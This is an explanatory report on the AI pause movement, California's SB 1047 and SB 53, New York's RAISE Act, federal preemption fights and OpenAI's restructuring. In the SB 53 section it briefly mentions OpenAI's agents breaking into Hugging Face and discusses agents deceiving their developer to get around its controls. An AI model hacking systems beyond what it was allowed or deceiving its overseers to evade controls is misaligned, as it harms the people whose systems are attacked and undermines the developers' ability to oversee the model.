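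Anews' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) gives attendance at the November protest in London as "hundreds". A correspondent for the Russian news agency TASS put the crowd at about 1,000. CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* gives the same figure as TASS, but it also includes the same quotation from a marcher, so it probably isn't a separate count.

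PauseAI UK says that attendance at its protests has doubled roughly every seven months. The doubling time $T$ between two protests $t$ months apart, with turnouts $N_0$ and $N_1$, is

$$T = \frac{t}{\log_2 (N_1/N_0)}$$

Growth from 20 people in November 2023 to 300 in February 2026 gives a doubling time of 6.9 months, so the claim is right if one accepts those two numbers. A reader of PauseAI UK's post objected that about half of the February 2026 marchers had come with Pull the Plug, which doesn't campaign for a pause. With 150 marchers instead of 300, the doubling time rises to 9.3 months. The reader also pointed out that turnout hadn't grown in the first six months, and that a protest in February 2025 had been unusually small.

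Miller largely agreed. He said nobody should take the exact figure of seven months seriously, although he thought 150 was too low because many people had come for both groups. He blamed the poor turnout in February 2025 on being too busy to organise it properly, and said attendance always depended on how much work went into a protest. That is hard to reconcile with his theory of why the movement grows. He thinks each person needs a certain amount of evidence before worrying about AI, so concern should spread as the models improve. If turnout mostly depends on the organisers' effort, the trend could end when they run out of money or time.

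The November march could have tested the claim, but the crowd counts are too rough to refute it. Nearly nine months had passed, so a seven-month doubling time predicted about 710 people starting from 300, or 360 starting from 150. "Hundreds" is compatible with either prediction. The TASS figure would exceed both, and if only 150 of the February marchers had come for PauseAI, it would mean the group's support had doubled about every three months. But if "hundreds" meant 300, the crowd hadn't grown since February.

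A sudden event may matter more than any trend. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone, while the news was full of reports of AI agents hacking companies. Within days, tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign, according to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). But at most about 1,000 people marched two months later. Even if only 20,000 people had signed up and all the marchers were among them, about one in 20 of those who signed up marched.

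Miller hopes that a serious accident will one day bring a million people onto the streets and force the prime minister to negotiate. The same sceptical reader estimated the odds at 0.5 per cent, by multiplying a 50 per cent chance that attendance keeps doubling, a 10 per cent chance of a big enough accident and a 10 per cent chance that the government responds. Miller objected that a government would be much more likely to act after an accident, and put the chance of an accident at 30 per cent. Assuming a 50 per cent chance that the government responds, the odds rise to 7.5 per cent. Both estimates are guesses, and the disagreement is mainly about how politicians behave in a crisis, with little dispute about protest.

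### Extinction risk and present harms

Campaigners who fear extinction want companies to stop training more capable models, whatever people use them for. Others object to present harms, such as surveillance, lost jobs, the use of artists' work without permission, or the water and electricity that data centres consume. A pause would do little for many of them, because existing models would stay in use. For example, an illustrator who has lost commissions to an image generator wouldn't regain them if companies stopped training better ones.

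The February march in London was an attempt to bring the two camps together. In its invitation, *PauseAI x Pull the Plug*, PauseAI UK asked the chief executive of every AI company to support a pause "in principle", meaning that the company would stop if all the others did and independent auditors checked. But the marchers had many other concerns. Transformer's reporter met illustrators with a flag reading "AI is the thief of everything" and found that the environment was one of the main topics of conversation. The people the reporter asked hadn't been following that week's big AI story, Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

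Some people in both camps disliked the joint march. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* is by a marcher who came out of concern about extinction and felt that the march was mostly about how bad billionaire technology bosses were. That marcher might go to another PauseAI protest, but probably not one organised with a group like Pull the Plug. One chant told "techbros" to get back in the basement, and PauseAI UK's members argued afterwards about whether to use the word. *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, a blog post by another marcher, makes the opposite complaint. It describes the speeches about extinction as hype for the AI industry, because they treated the technology as enormously powerful, and calls them the worst possible basis for a popular front.

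Irreplaceable tried a bigger coalition that autumn, with 18 partner organisations for its walkout on 20 October. They included the union National Nurses United, the youth climate group Sunrise Movement, Gen-Z for Change and Women's March. PauseAI was not a partner, but two other groups concerned about human extinction from AI were, Stop the AI Race and Evitable, a nonprofit started by the AI researcher David Krueger.

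The partners could unite because each had some reason to want a freeze, and it didn't have to be the same one. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* put warnings from AI company staff about human extinction on the same page as complaints about stolen work and climate damage. Local organisers chose their own emphasis. Students at Florida A&M University talked about surveillance and software that rejects job applicants, as WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout* reports. In Boston, the president of the Massachusetts Teachers Association asked for "educators, not ed-tech", according to Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026).

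The walkout was widespread but not clearly large. Only about two dozen people gathered outside OpenAI's San Francisco office, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). If turnout was similar in all 50 places, about 1,200 people took part across the country. Turnout may have been higher elsewhere, since the organisers in Boston expected students from seven universities.

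### Whether a broad coalition dilutes the demand

Miller argues for a broad movement because few people start by worrying about extinction. Unemployment and autonomous weapons are easier to imagine, and someone who joins because of them may come to worry about the other risks. PauseAI has planned for some time to ally with artists, parents, climate activists and unions. The organisers da Rui and Fournes, who are not neutral witnesses, claim that at the assembly after the February march, people who had come because of present harms arrived at the idea of a pause by themselves.

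The same two authors also fear that the movement could turn into a general campaign against AI. A founding director of PauseAI Australia, replying to their essay, estimated that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other grievances. PauseAI has tried to prevent this drift by requiring chapters to accept its core documents and allowing the central organisation to take the name away from any chapter that contradicts them. The name also helps, since a group called PauseAI can't easily drop the demand for a pause.

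Campaigners disagree about what should end a freeze. PauseAI wants development to stop until researchers know how to make powerful AI safe. The organisers of the October walkout wanted it to stop until the public had more say, a share of the economic benefits and stronger safety protections. A government could meet much of the walkout's demand with a new tax and a public consultation while letting training continue. People who fear extinction would then have helped win other campaigners' demands but not their own.

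On the other hand, the movement has no victory of its own to protect yet. European opponents of GM crops also broadened their case well beyond food safety. This helped them and carried little risk, because every partner wanted to keep the crops out. The partners in an AI coalition agree on slowing down but want rather different things afterwards. This suggests that a broad coalition is useful for getting the subject onto the political agenda but risky when the law is being written, because each partner will have its own priorities.

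Irreplaceable compares its freeze to the nuclear freeze movement of the early 1980s, which drew a million people to New York's Central Park in June 1982. It says on its website that Washington and Moscow then "stepped back from the brink". The movement's turnout is a more encouraging precedent than its results. The two governments never adopted the freeze, and historians still dispute why they signed their first treaty to scrap a whole class of nuclear missiles five years after the rally.

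PauseAI UK organised the November march alone, and Pull the Plug, another British group, called its own for 5 December. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists misinformation, copyright, surveillance and the environment among its reasons, but doesn't mention extinction. The march has climate, trade union and student blocs.

### Hunger strikes, blockades and violence

In early September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, demanding that the company end its work on ever more powerful AI. A few days later Trazzi and another activist, Denys Sheremet, began one outside Google DeepMind in London. They asked only that Hassabis publicly commit to releasing no more frontier models if other companies did the same. Trazzi stopped after about a week because of his health, Sheremet after a little over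 two weeks and Reichstadter after about a month. Neither company met the demands. Newspapers around the world reported the three men's demands, which had rarely happened with marches of a few dozen people.

Stop AI also practised civil disobedience. Its members repeatedly blocked the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco offices, and the police arrested several of them. They wanted a trial so they could argue that they had acted to prevent a greater harm. In November 2025 an investigator for the public defender walked onto a stage where Altman was speaking and served him with a subpoena to testify.

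Later that month OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside after a threat from a man who had belonged to Stop AI. The group said he had attacked another member and seemed to have abandoned non-violence. It also said it had warned the police and the company. In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house. The police arrested a 20-year-old man who had posted on PauseAI's Discord server, and PauseAI condemned the attack.

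All of these groups reject violence, and Pull The Plug's *Let People Control AI* describes the movement as "non-violent". Da Rui and Fournes of PauseAI list an association with violence among the main ways their movement could fail, and think the damage would be catastrophic unless the group acted at once. They would respond by publicly dissociating themselves from anyone who advocates violence.

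That works well for allies and chapters, which the organisation can expel, but it doesn't help much with a stranger who reads the chat for a while and then acts alone. The campaigns spread the belief that a few companies are about to kill everybody, and someone who truly believes this might conclude that violence is justified. Campaigners have to answer that an attack would be wrong and wouldn't work either, since another company would continue the research and politicians would avoid the movement. But the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also warned about extinction, in a 2023 statement they all signed that put the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

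### What the polls measure

Most polls find that a majority supports slowing AI down, but its size depends heavily on how the question is worded. In April 2023, soon after FLI's letter, the polling company YouGov described the proposed six-month pause to Americans in several ways, and between 58 and 61 per cent supported it. The research group Rethink Priorities asked a version intended to be more balanced and found 51 per cent in favour and 25 per cent against.

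Stronger demands can win more support than weaker ones if the wording helps. A British poll by YouGov and ControlAI that October found that 60 per cent favoured a worldwide ban on AI smarter than humans, and 74 per cent thought it crucial to keep AI from exceeding human abilities (Campaign for AI Safety, 2023). A permanent ban is much more drastic than a six-month pause, yet it got about as much support. "Smarter than humans" sounds alarming, whereas "more powerful than GPT-4" means little to most people.

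FLI published a poll of Americans with its superintelligence statement in October 2025. About 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. This is the most favourable wording, because it's hard to say that one wants an unsafe and uncontrollable machine. Respondents also didn't have to choose between a pause and cheaper medicines, or say what they would want if China carried on.

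Campaign groups paid for two of these polls, which is a reason to check the wording but not to discard the results. Even on the least favourable question, supporters outnumbered opponents two to one. But the polls are a poor measure of how much people care, which elected politicians need to know. Someone who agrees with a pollster that companies should slow down may never think about it again, let alone vote on it. PauseAI's organisers would agree, since their whole strategy assumes that public concern is widespread but disorganised.

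### How the companies answered

Most AI companies have not responded to the demand for a pause. Campaigners most often cite Hassabis as the exception. Asked in an interview at Davos in January 2026 whether he would favour a pause if every other company and country took part, he said he thought so. PauseAI (2026) told the marchers that he "would support a pause in principle" and called on OpenAI's and Anthropic's chief executives to say the same.

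The remark committed Google DeepMind to nothing, because its condition is very unlikely to be met. In Baron and Diermeier's terms, a company that accepts a conditional pause loses almost no expected profit, so even a small protest might extract the promise. The promise could still be useful. Each company says it can't stop because the others won't, and a public promise from all of them would weaken that excuse. That may be why most chief executives haven't made one, although they may simply see no benefit in answering a few hundred marchers.

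Anthropic had made a stronger commitment than Hassabis but later withdrew it. From 2023 its safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, included a pledge to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The pledge didn't depend on competitors pausing too, but it had exceptions. The first version allowed looser rules in an extreme emergency caused by a reckless actor, and under the 2024 version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without adequate safeguards. The company removed the pledge in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026, four days before the London march. Under the new policy, Anthropic will not pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor.

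Anthropic argued that if the more careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. PauseAI doesn't really disagree. Da Rui and Fournes write that pausing unilaterally is no long-term answer, and they quote with approval Anthropic's later statement that the world should have the option to slow or pause. But the old pledge had been one of the few that outsiders could hold a company to. Google had dropped its promise on weapons in much the same way a year earlier, and Anthropic's staff and critics had no more power to prevent the reversal than Google's had. Amodei's call in September for companies to pace themselves partly restored the idea, but it depends on other companies joining in, and he still rejects a pause.

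By then the British campaigners had changed their target from AI companies to the government. In February they marched past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google, and in November they went from the BBC to Downing Street. The government's reply so far is a September speech to trade unionists by Louise Haigh, the prime minister's deputy, who said ministers needed to "heed the warnings" and were ready to work with other countries.

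## AI safety bills in California, New York and Congress

Many campaigners who worried about catastrophic risks from AI wanted rules for companies training larger models, rather than a pause. They began in California, where most of the leading American developers are based. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act.

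In California, a bill's "sponsors" are outside groups that help to draft it and gather support. Wiener's press release on the California State Senate website lists three. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the charity that organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Encode Justice, now called Encode, began as a student campaign against the use of algorithms in bail decisions. Economic Security California Action works mainly on poverty and corporate power, and its director, Teri Olle, presented the bill as a way to hold large technology companies to account. The sponsors therefore came from both camps that later marched together uneasily in London, but they had agreed on the bill's text.

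### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered AI models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and more than $100 million worth of computing power to train. Few if any existing models were that large when the legislature voted. The bill also applied to companies that modified a covered model, if the modification was big enough and cost more than $10 million.

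Developers had to take "reasonable care" to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, for example from a biological weapon, a cyberattack on infrastructure, or crimes that a model committed with little human supervision. Before training a model, a developer had to write a safety protocol, protect the model from theft and make sure it could shut the model down. The developer then had to test the model and could not release it if the risk was still unreasonable.

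Starting in 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer every year. Developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general, and would have been barred from punishing employees who reported dangers. Cloud computing companies would have had to identify any customer renting enough computing power to train a covered model.

American law already generally requires companies to take reasonable care. SB 1047 listed factors for courts to consider in deciding whether an AI developer had done so, including how its safety protocol compared with those of similar developers. A company that took fewer precautions than its competitors would have been easier to sue after a disaster.

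### How the companies divided

Anthropic first told the legislature that it would support the bill if it were amended. After the Assembly amended it in August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the new version was about halfway between the original and what the company had suggested. It believed that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, but was "not certain of this". It liked the requirement that companies adopt a safety protocol and be honest about it, because some companies had no protocol and others had vague ones. It still disliked the attorney general's power to seek a court order before any harm occurred, and thought the whistleblower protections were open to abuse. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) listed Anthropic among the supporters, which made the company sound more enthusiastic than its letter did.

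OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models because it had the experts on weapons and national security and because different rules in each state would slow the industry. It also warned that engineers and companies might leave California. Wiener replied that OpenAI hadn't criticised a single provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This was nearly true, since the letter was mostly about who should regulate AI and contained little about what the rules should be. The warning about companies leaving was weak because the bill's definition of a developer didn't depend on where the developer had its offices.

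When the two companies disagreed about Congress, OpenAI pointed to an executive order by President Biden and several promising bills. Anthropic agreed that federal rules would be better in theory but doubted that Congress would act in time. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and Congress still hadn't passed a law on frontier AI safety by December 2026.

Google and Meta also sent Wiener letters of concern. ThePrint reported that Meta said the bill threatened to make California an unfavourable place to develop AI. Meta had particular reason to worry because it let anyone download and modify its models, and under SB 1047 the original developer kept some responsibility for modified copies. Meta's largest model that summer had taken a little under 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train, so its next one might well have crossed the threshold.

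Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, campaigned against the bill more aggressively than any of the developers. It argued that start-ups depend on models that large companies publish freely, and that those companies would stop publishing them if they could be sued for what other people did with them. Musk came out in favour of the bill in late August, describing the decision as a tough call, although his own company, xAI, was building models large enough to be covered.

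In September, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed a letter asking Newsom to approve the bill. Like those who signed "Pacing the Frontier" two years later, they were appealing to the state, but most of them worked, or had worked, for companies that had publicly opposed the bill.

### Disputed claims and late amendments

Some of the arguments against SB 1047 were false or badly exaggerated. Opponents said developers could go to prison if someone misused their model. An earlier version required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, but that penalty would have applied to deliberate lies, not mistakes, and the August amendments removed it. Opponents also said that every open model would need a built-in kill switch. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its analysis that downloaded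 models would not contain one, and the final text required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled.

KQED reported that the AI researcher Andrew Ng asked whether start-ups should have to hire lawyers and auditors "to guard against purely hypothetical risks". Hardly any start-up spends $100 million on training one model, so most would not have needed an auditor. The objection was stronger against the early version of the bill, which, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee, had no cost threshold and also covered some models trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations.

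A stronger objection was that nobody knew what reasonable care meant for a technology whose safety methods were still being researched, so a cautious company might keep its models private rather than risk a court ruling against it. Scientists disagreed about the bill. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation". In a statement published by CalChamber (2024), the news service of the California Chamber of Commerce, academic AI researchers described its benefits as "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical".

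The August amendments also dropped a planned new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had happened. The changes won over Anthropic but hardly any of the opponents. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged them in a letter to the Assembly's speaker but still saw "substantial problems". In its *Floor Alert* (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that no amendments could fix the bill. Anthropic thought the bill's supporters were partly responsible for this opposition because they had paid too little attention to unnecessary burdens until very late.

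### The veto

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also said it took no account of whether a system was used for risky purposes. But he agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

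The size threshold probably wasn't his main reason, because a year later he signed a law that had the same threshold and also spared smaller companies most of its requirements. The pressure on him had been unusually strong. Nancy Pelosi, a former speaker of the House of Representatives, and other Democrats from California's delegation in Congress had publicly opposed the bill, and OpenAI noted in its letter how rare it was for them to ask a governor for a veto.

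Newsom then appointed a working group to advise him on frontier models. One of its three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had written against SB 1047 and whose start-up had funding from Andreessen Horowitz. The group nevertheless endorsed several of the failed bill's main ideas in June 2025, recommending that developers publish their safety practices, report incidents and protect whistleblowers.

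### How the sponsors rebuilt the bill as SB 53

Wiener wrote those recommendations into SB 53. Encode and Economic Security California Action were sponsors again, this time with the Secure AI Project. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called the bill a "very light-touch approach" focused on transparency. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but it doesn't set the standards the framework has to meet.

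The bill became weaker still in its last weeks. Amendments of 5 September 2025 removed the independent audits due to begin in 2030 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed whistleblower protections for contractors and let companies withhold from the public their risk assessments of models used only internally, although the state still receives summaries.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
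|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and $100 million in training costs | More than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Main duty | Reasonable care to avoid critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Release of dangerous models | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Ability to shut down | Required | Not required |
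| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety risks |
| Largest fines | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| New oversight body | Board of Frontier Models | None |
| Public computing cluster (CalCompute) | Planned | Planned |

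A first fine under SB 1047 could have reached $100 million for a model that cost $1 billion to train. That fine would have applied only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, whereas companies can also be fined under SB 53 for failing to produce a required document. However, a $1 million fine under SB 53 is at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company that has to publish a framework.

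The two bills also define incidents differently. SB 1047 would have required developers to report a model that did something no user had asked for, if this clearly increased the risk of critical harm. Most of the categories in SB 53 require an injury, a death or catastrophic damage. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. On a plain reading, SB 53 would have required a report only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. SB 1047 would probably have covered the attack whether or not they had deceived OpenAI.

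Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the amendments. The committee's list of supporters has 56 entries, including unions, children's charities and the University of California, but Encode appears three times under different names. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups asked for further changes. They argued that the law should apply to any dangerous model, even if its developer is small, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek. A year earlier, the bill's opponents had mostly worried about burdening small developers.

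OpenAI didn't endorse the bill. In August it asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had already made similar commitments to the federal government or the European Union. Encode said OpenAI had subpoenaed it that month, partly to obtain its messages about SB 53. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after his veto. OpenAI then welcomed a provision in the final text that allows the state to accept an equally strict federal rule in place of its own. Meta called the law a positive step.

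### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature had already passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act by large majorities in June 2025. Assembly member Alex Bores, who later ran for Congress, and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it. Like SB 53, it required developers to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents, but it gave them only 72 hours to report. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Unlike SB 53, it also kept a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

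In New York the governor can take until the end of the year to decide on a bill, and can sign it on condition that the legislature later passes agreed amendments. This gave the industry six months to lobby Governor Kathy Hochul. Trade groups asked her for a veto or large changes, and the AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, ran online advertisements against the act. At one point Hochul proposed replacing nearly all of its text with California's.

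She signed the act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to remove the release ban and cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million. In return, the compromise kept the 72-hour deadline and created a small office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result and asked Congress to follow. The legislature passed the amendments in early 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

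On the five-point scale, the lobbying counts as opposition and the later praise as support, but the two were connected. Once California had a law, a similar one in New York added very little burden for companies, and the industry mainly wanted to keep New York's law close to California's.

### The campaign against federal preemption

Companies that wanted no state AI laws at all could also seek preemption, in which Congress passes a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. OpenAI asked the Trump administration for preemption in March 2025. That May, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws to Trump's tax and spending bill, and several of the largest technology companies lobbied for the ban. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei opposed it in the New York Times, arguing that ten years was far too long for such a fast-moving technology.

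The coalition against the ban was much broader than the one behind SB 1047. It included 40 state attorneys general from both parties, 260 state legislators, 17 Republican governors, the Teamsters union and child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media. Few of them were thinking about frontier models. The attorneys general wanted to keep their laws against deepfakes and fraud, parents wanted rules for chatbots, and musicians wanted to keep a Tennessee law against AI imitations of their voices. They could work together without agreeing on what AI laws should say because they all wanted states to remain free to write them.

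Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a shorter ban with exceptions for children and artists, then abandoned it after child-safety groups and others objected. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The opposition was smaller than that vote suggests, since even Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was clear he would lose.

Republican leaders tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill that autumn and failed again. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argued that no president could cancel state laws on his own. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group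 EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), EPIC made the same objection when the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July 2026 to declare that some state AI laws conflicted with federal rules.

The administration's pressure worked on some states before any court had ruled, though Butler may be right about the law. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. After xAI and the Justice Department sued, the state replaced it in May 2026 with a weaker law that mostly requires companies to notify people. In Utah, a Republican legislator named Doug Fiefia proposed a bill much like SB 53. It passed a House committee without dissent, but the White House told the state Senate that it was "unfixable" and it died there, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia's defiance didn't seem to bother voters, and in June he beat a sitting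 state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote.

Congress meanwhile considered setting federal safety rules in exchange for preempting state laws. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Unions, consumer groups and House Democrats attacked the freeze. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group considered the federal rules offered in exchange too weak. On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the freeze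 to challenge other state laws in court.

The FRONTIER Act, the formal bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, was narrower. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. These areas include the core of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. States could still protect children, decide what their own agencies buy and make rules for companies that use AI.

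### Preemption after the 2026 elections

On 19 November, after the Democrats had won both chambers of Congress, Trahan published a plan to turn the FRONTIER Act into a "floor" that would override only state laws with weaker protections. The new version would also require audits of AI systems that help to build their successors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte hadn't agreed to these changes by the start of December.

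A federal floor, which would allow states to have more protective laws, would give campaigners most of what they have asked for since 2025, but it might be difficult to apply. If a state required faster incident reports than the federal law but set lower fines, someone would have to decide whether the state's law was more protective overall.

It would also give the industry much less of what it wants. Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), said in December that the goal was a single national standard, and that different rules in each state were hardest on small businesses. At the same event, Fiefia criticised the proposed three-year freeze on state laws, calling three years "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA's economist has estimated that preemption would save the federal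 government about $600 billion by 2035. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) points out that nearly all of that is extra tax revenue, based on the assumption that AI would be adopted faster.

CCIA also counted 131 state AI laws passed in 2025, so the complaint about a patchwork has some basis. That complaint is less convincing for frontier safety laws, because New York rewrote its law to resemble California's. A company that can report an incident within New York's 72 hours can also meet California's usual limit of 15 days.

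Congress will not pass an AI bill quickly. The Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 they need to overcome a filibuster, and Trump can veto any bill that reaches him. Until it does, the state laws stand unless a court strikes them down.

### Whether the laws change anything

Sceptics say that companies support only the rules they already follow, and Anthropic's letter on SB 53 is good evidence for this view. In it, Anthropic told the legislature that the requirements would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". As with the conditional pause that Hassabis accepted, agreeing requires almost nothing of such a company. It also fits the sceptics' view that Anthropic gave only hesitant approval to an earlier bill with audits and a ban on unsafe releases, but endorsed its successor, which had neither.

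Anthropic answered that without the law, companies might "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs in order to compete". The law also covers companies that had never adopted a safety policy, and makes it illegal to mislead the public about one. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its published framework required. OpenAI denied it, and the two disagreed about what the framework meant. Such a violation can now lead to a fine, whereas a year earlier it would only have broken a voluntary promise.

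But the law binds a company only to its current framework. That same month, nearly two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic revised its safety policy to remove its pledge to pause. The law lets a developer weaken its promises this way, but a developer that makes a material change to its framework has to publish the new version within 30 days and explain why. SB 1047 would have been stricter, because a court could have found a developer's precautions unreasonable even if the developer had followed its own protocol.

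Outside audits would be a better test of the companies' support, since most developers have never let an auditor they didn't choose check their compliance and publish the result. The audit requirement was removed from SB 53 in September 2025, but a year later Trump's voluntary accord and the FRONTIER Act both included audits. Two other California bills from 2025 covered who could assess AI companies and under what rules. An early version of SB 813 would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI models and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 would make AI auditors register with the state and follow rules on conflicts of interest.

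## OpenAI and the nonprofits that opposed its restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charitable nonprofit in Delaware, which gave its critics a way to challenge it that campaigners against most other AI companies didn't have. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most valuable work better than people, benefits all of humanity. Building such systems soon cost more than donors would give. Microsoft and other backers offered billions of dollars but wanted a return, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm that shared its profits with investors up to a cap. These investors had no vote on management decisions (Fortune, 2025). The nonprofit's board stayed in control, and any profits above the caps belonged to the nonprofit.

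In November 2023 the board used its control to dismiss Altman. He returned within days, but investors now disliked an arrangement that allowed the board to remove him. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the business into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The PBC would run everything. The nonprofit would own some of the PBC's shares and spend its own money on health care, education and science.

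A charity has no shareholders who can sue if its directors give away its assets, so American states give that power to their attorneys general. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case meant "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also had jurisdiction because OpenAI operated from San Francisco. Either could go to court to block the restructuring, so in practice OpenAI needed the consent of both.

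### Two campaigns, over money and control

Californian foundations, civil rights groups and labour advocates formed a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI, which has grown to more than 60 organisations, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. They wanted wealth built up for a charitable purpose to stay with charity. California had set a precedent in the 1990s, when the health insurer Blue Cross of California became a for-profit business and the state made it hand over about $3 billion to two new health foundations.

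A second group cared more about who would control AGI. Page Hedley, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, organised an open letter to the two attorneys general with lawyers from Encode and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. *Not For Private Gain*, dated 17 April 2025, had more than 30 signatories, including Hinton, Russell and at least nine former OpenAI employees. The signatories asked the attorneys general to stop the restructuring and protect the charity's purpose. Hedley told the Associated Press, in a story carried by MarketBeat, that he was ultimately worried about "who owns and controls this technology once it's created".

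The Midas Project, whose only employee was its founder, Tyler Johnston, compiled documents and press reports on OpenAI's governance in the *OpenAI Files*, which ran to about 50 pages. They covered, among other things, directors' business interests that might conflict with their duties. Such a small group could do this because the work required a lot of reading but no access to OpenAI.

### What OpenAI conceded

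On 5 May 2025, less than three weeks after the letter, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the business after all. It still planned to create a public benefit corporation and to remove the caps on investors' profits. The campaigners' follow-up letter to the attorneys general (2025) said this might be "a step in the right direction" but asked for details. "Control" can mean anything from making a company's daily decisions to electing its directors once a year.

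OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October, after the attorneys general had obtained 20 concessions, by the campaigners' count. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares the result with the old structure and the original plan.

| | Structure from 2019 | Proposal of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Manages the business | None beyond that of a minority shareholder | Appoints the PBC's directors; can halt the release of a model |
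| Mission or profit | Mission first | Directors balance the two | Mission alone on safety and security; otherwise a balance |
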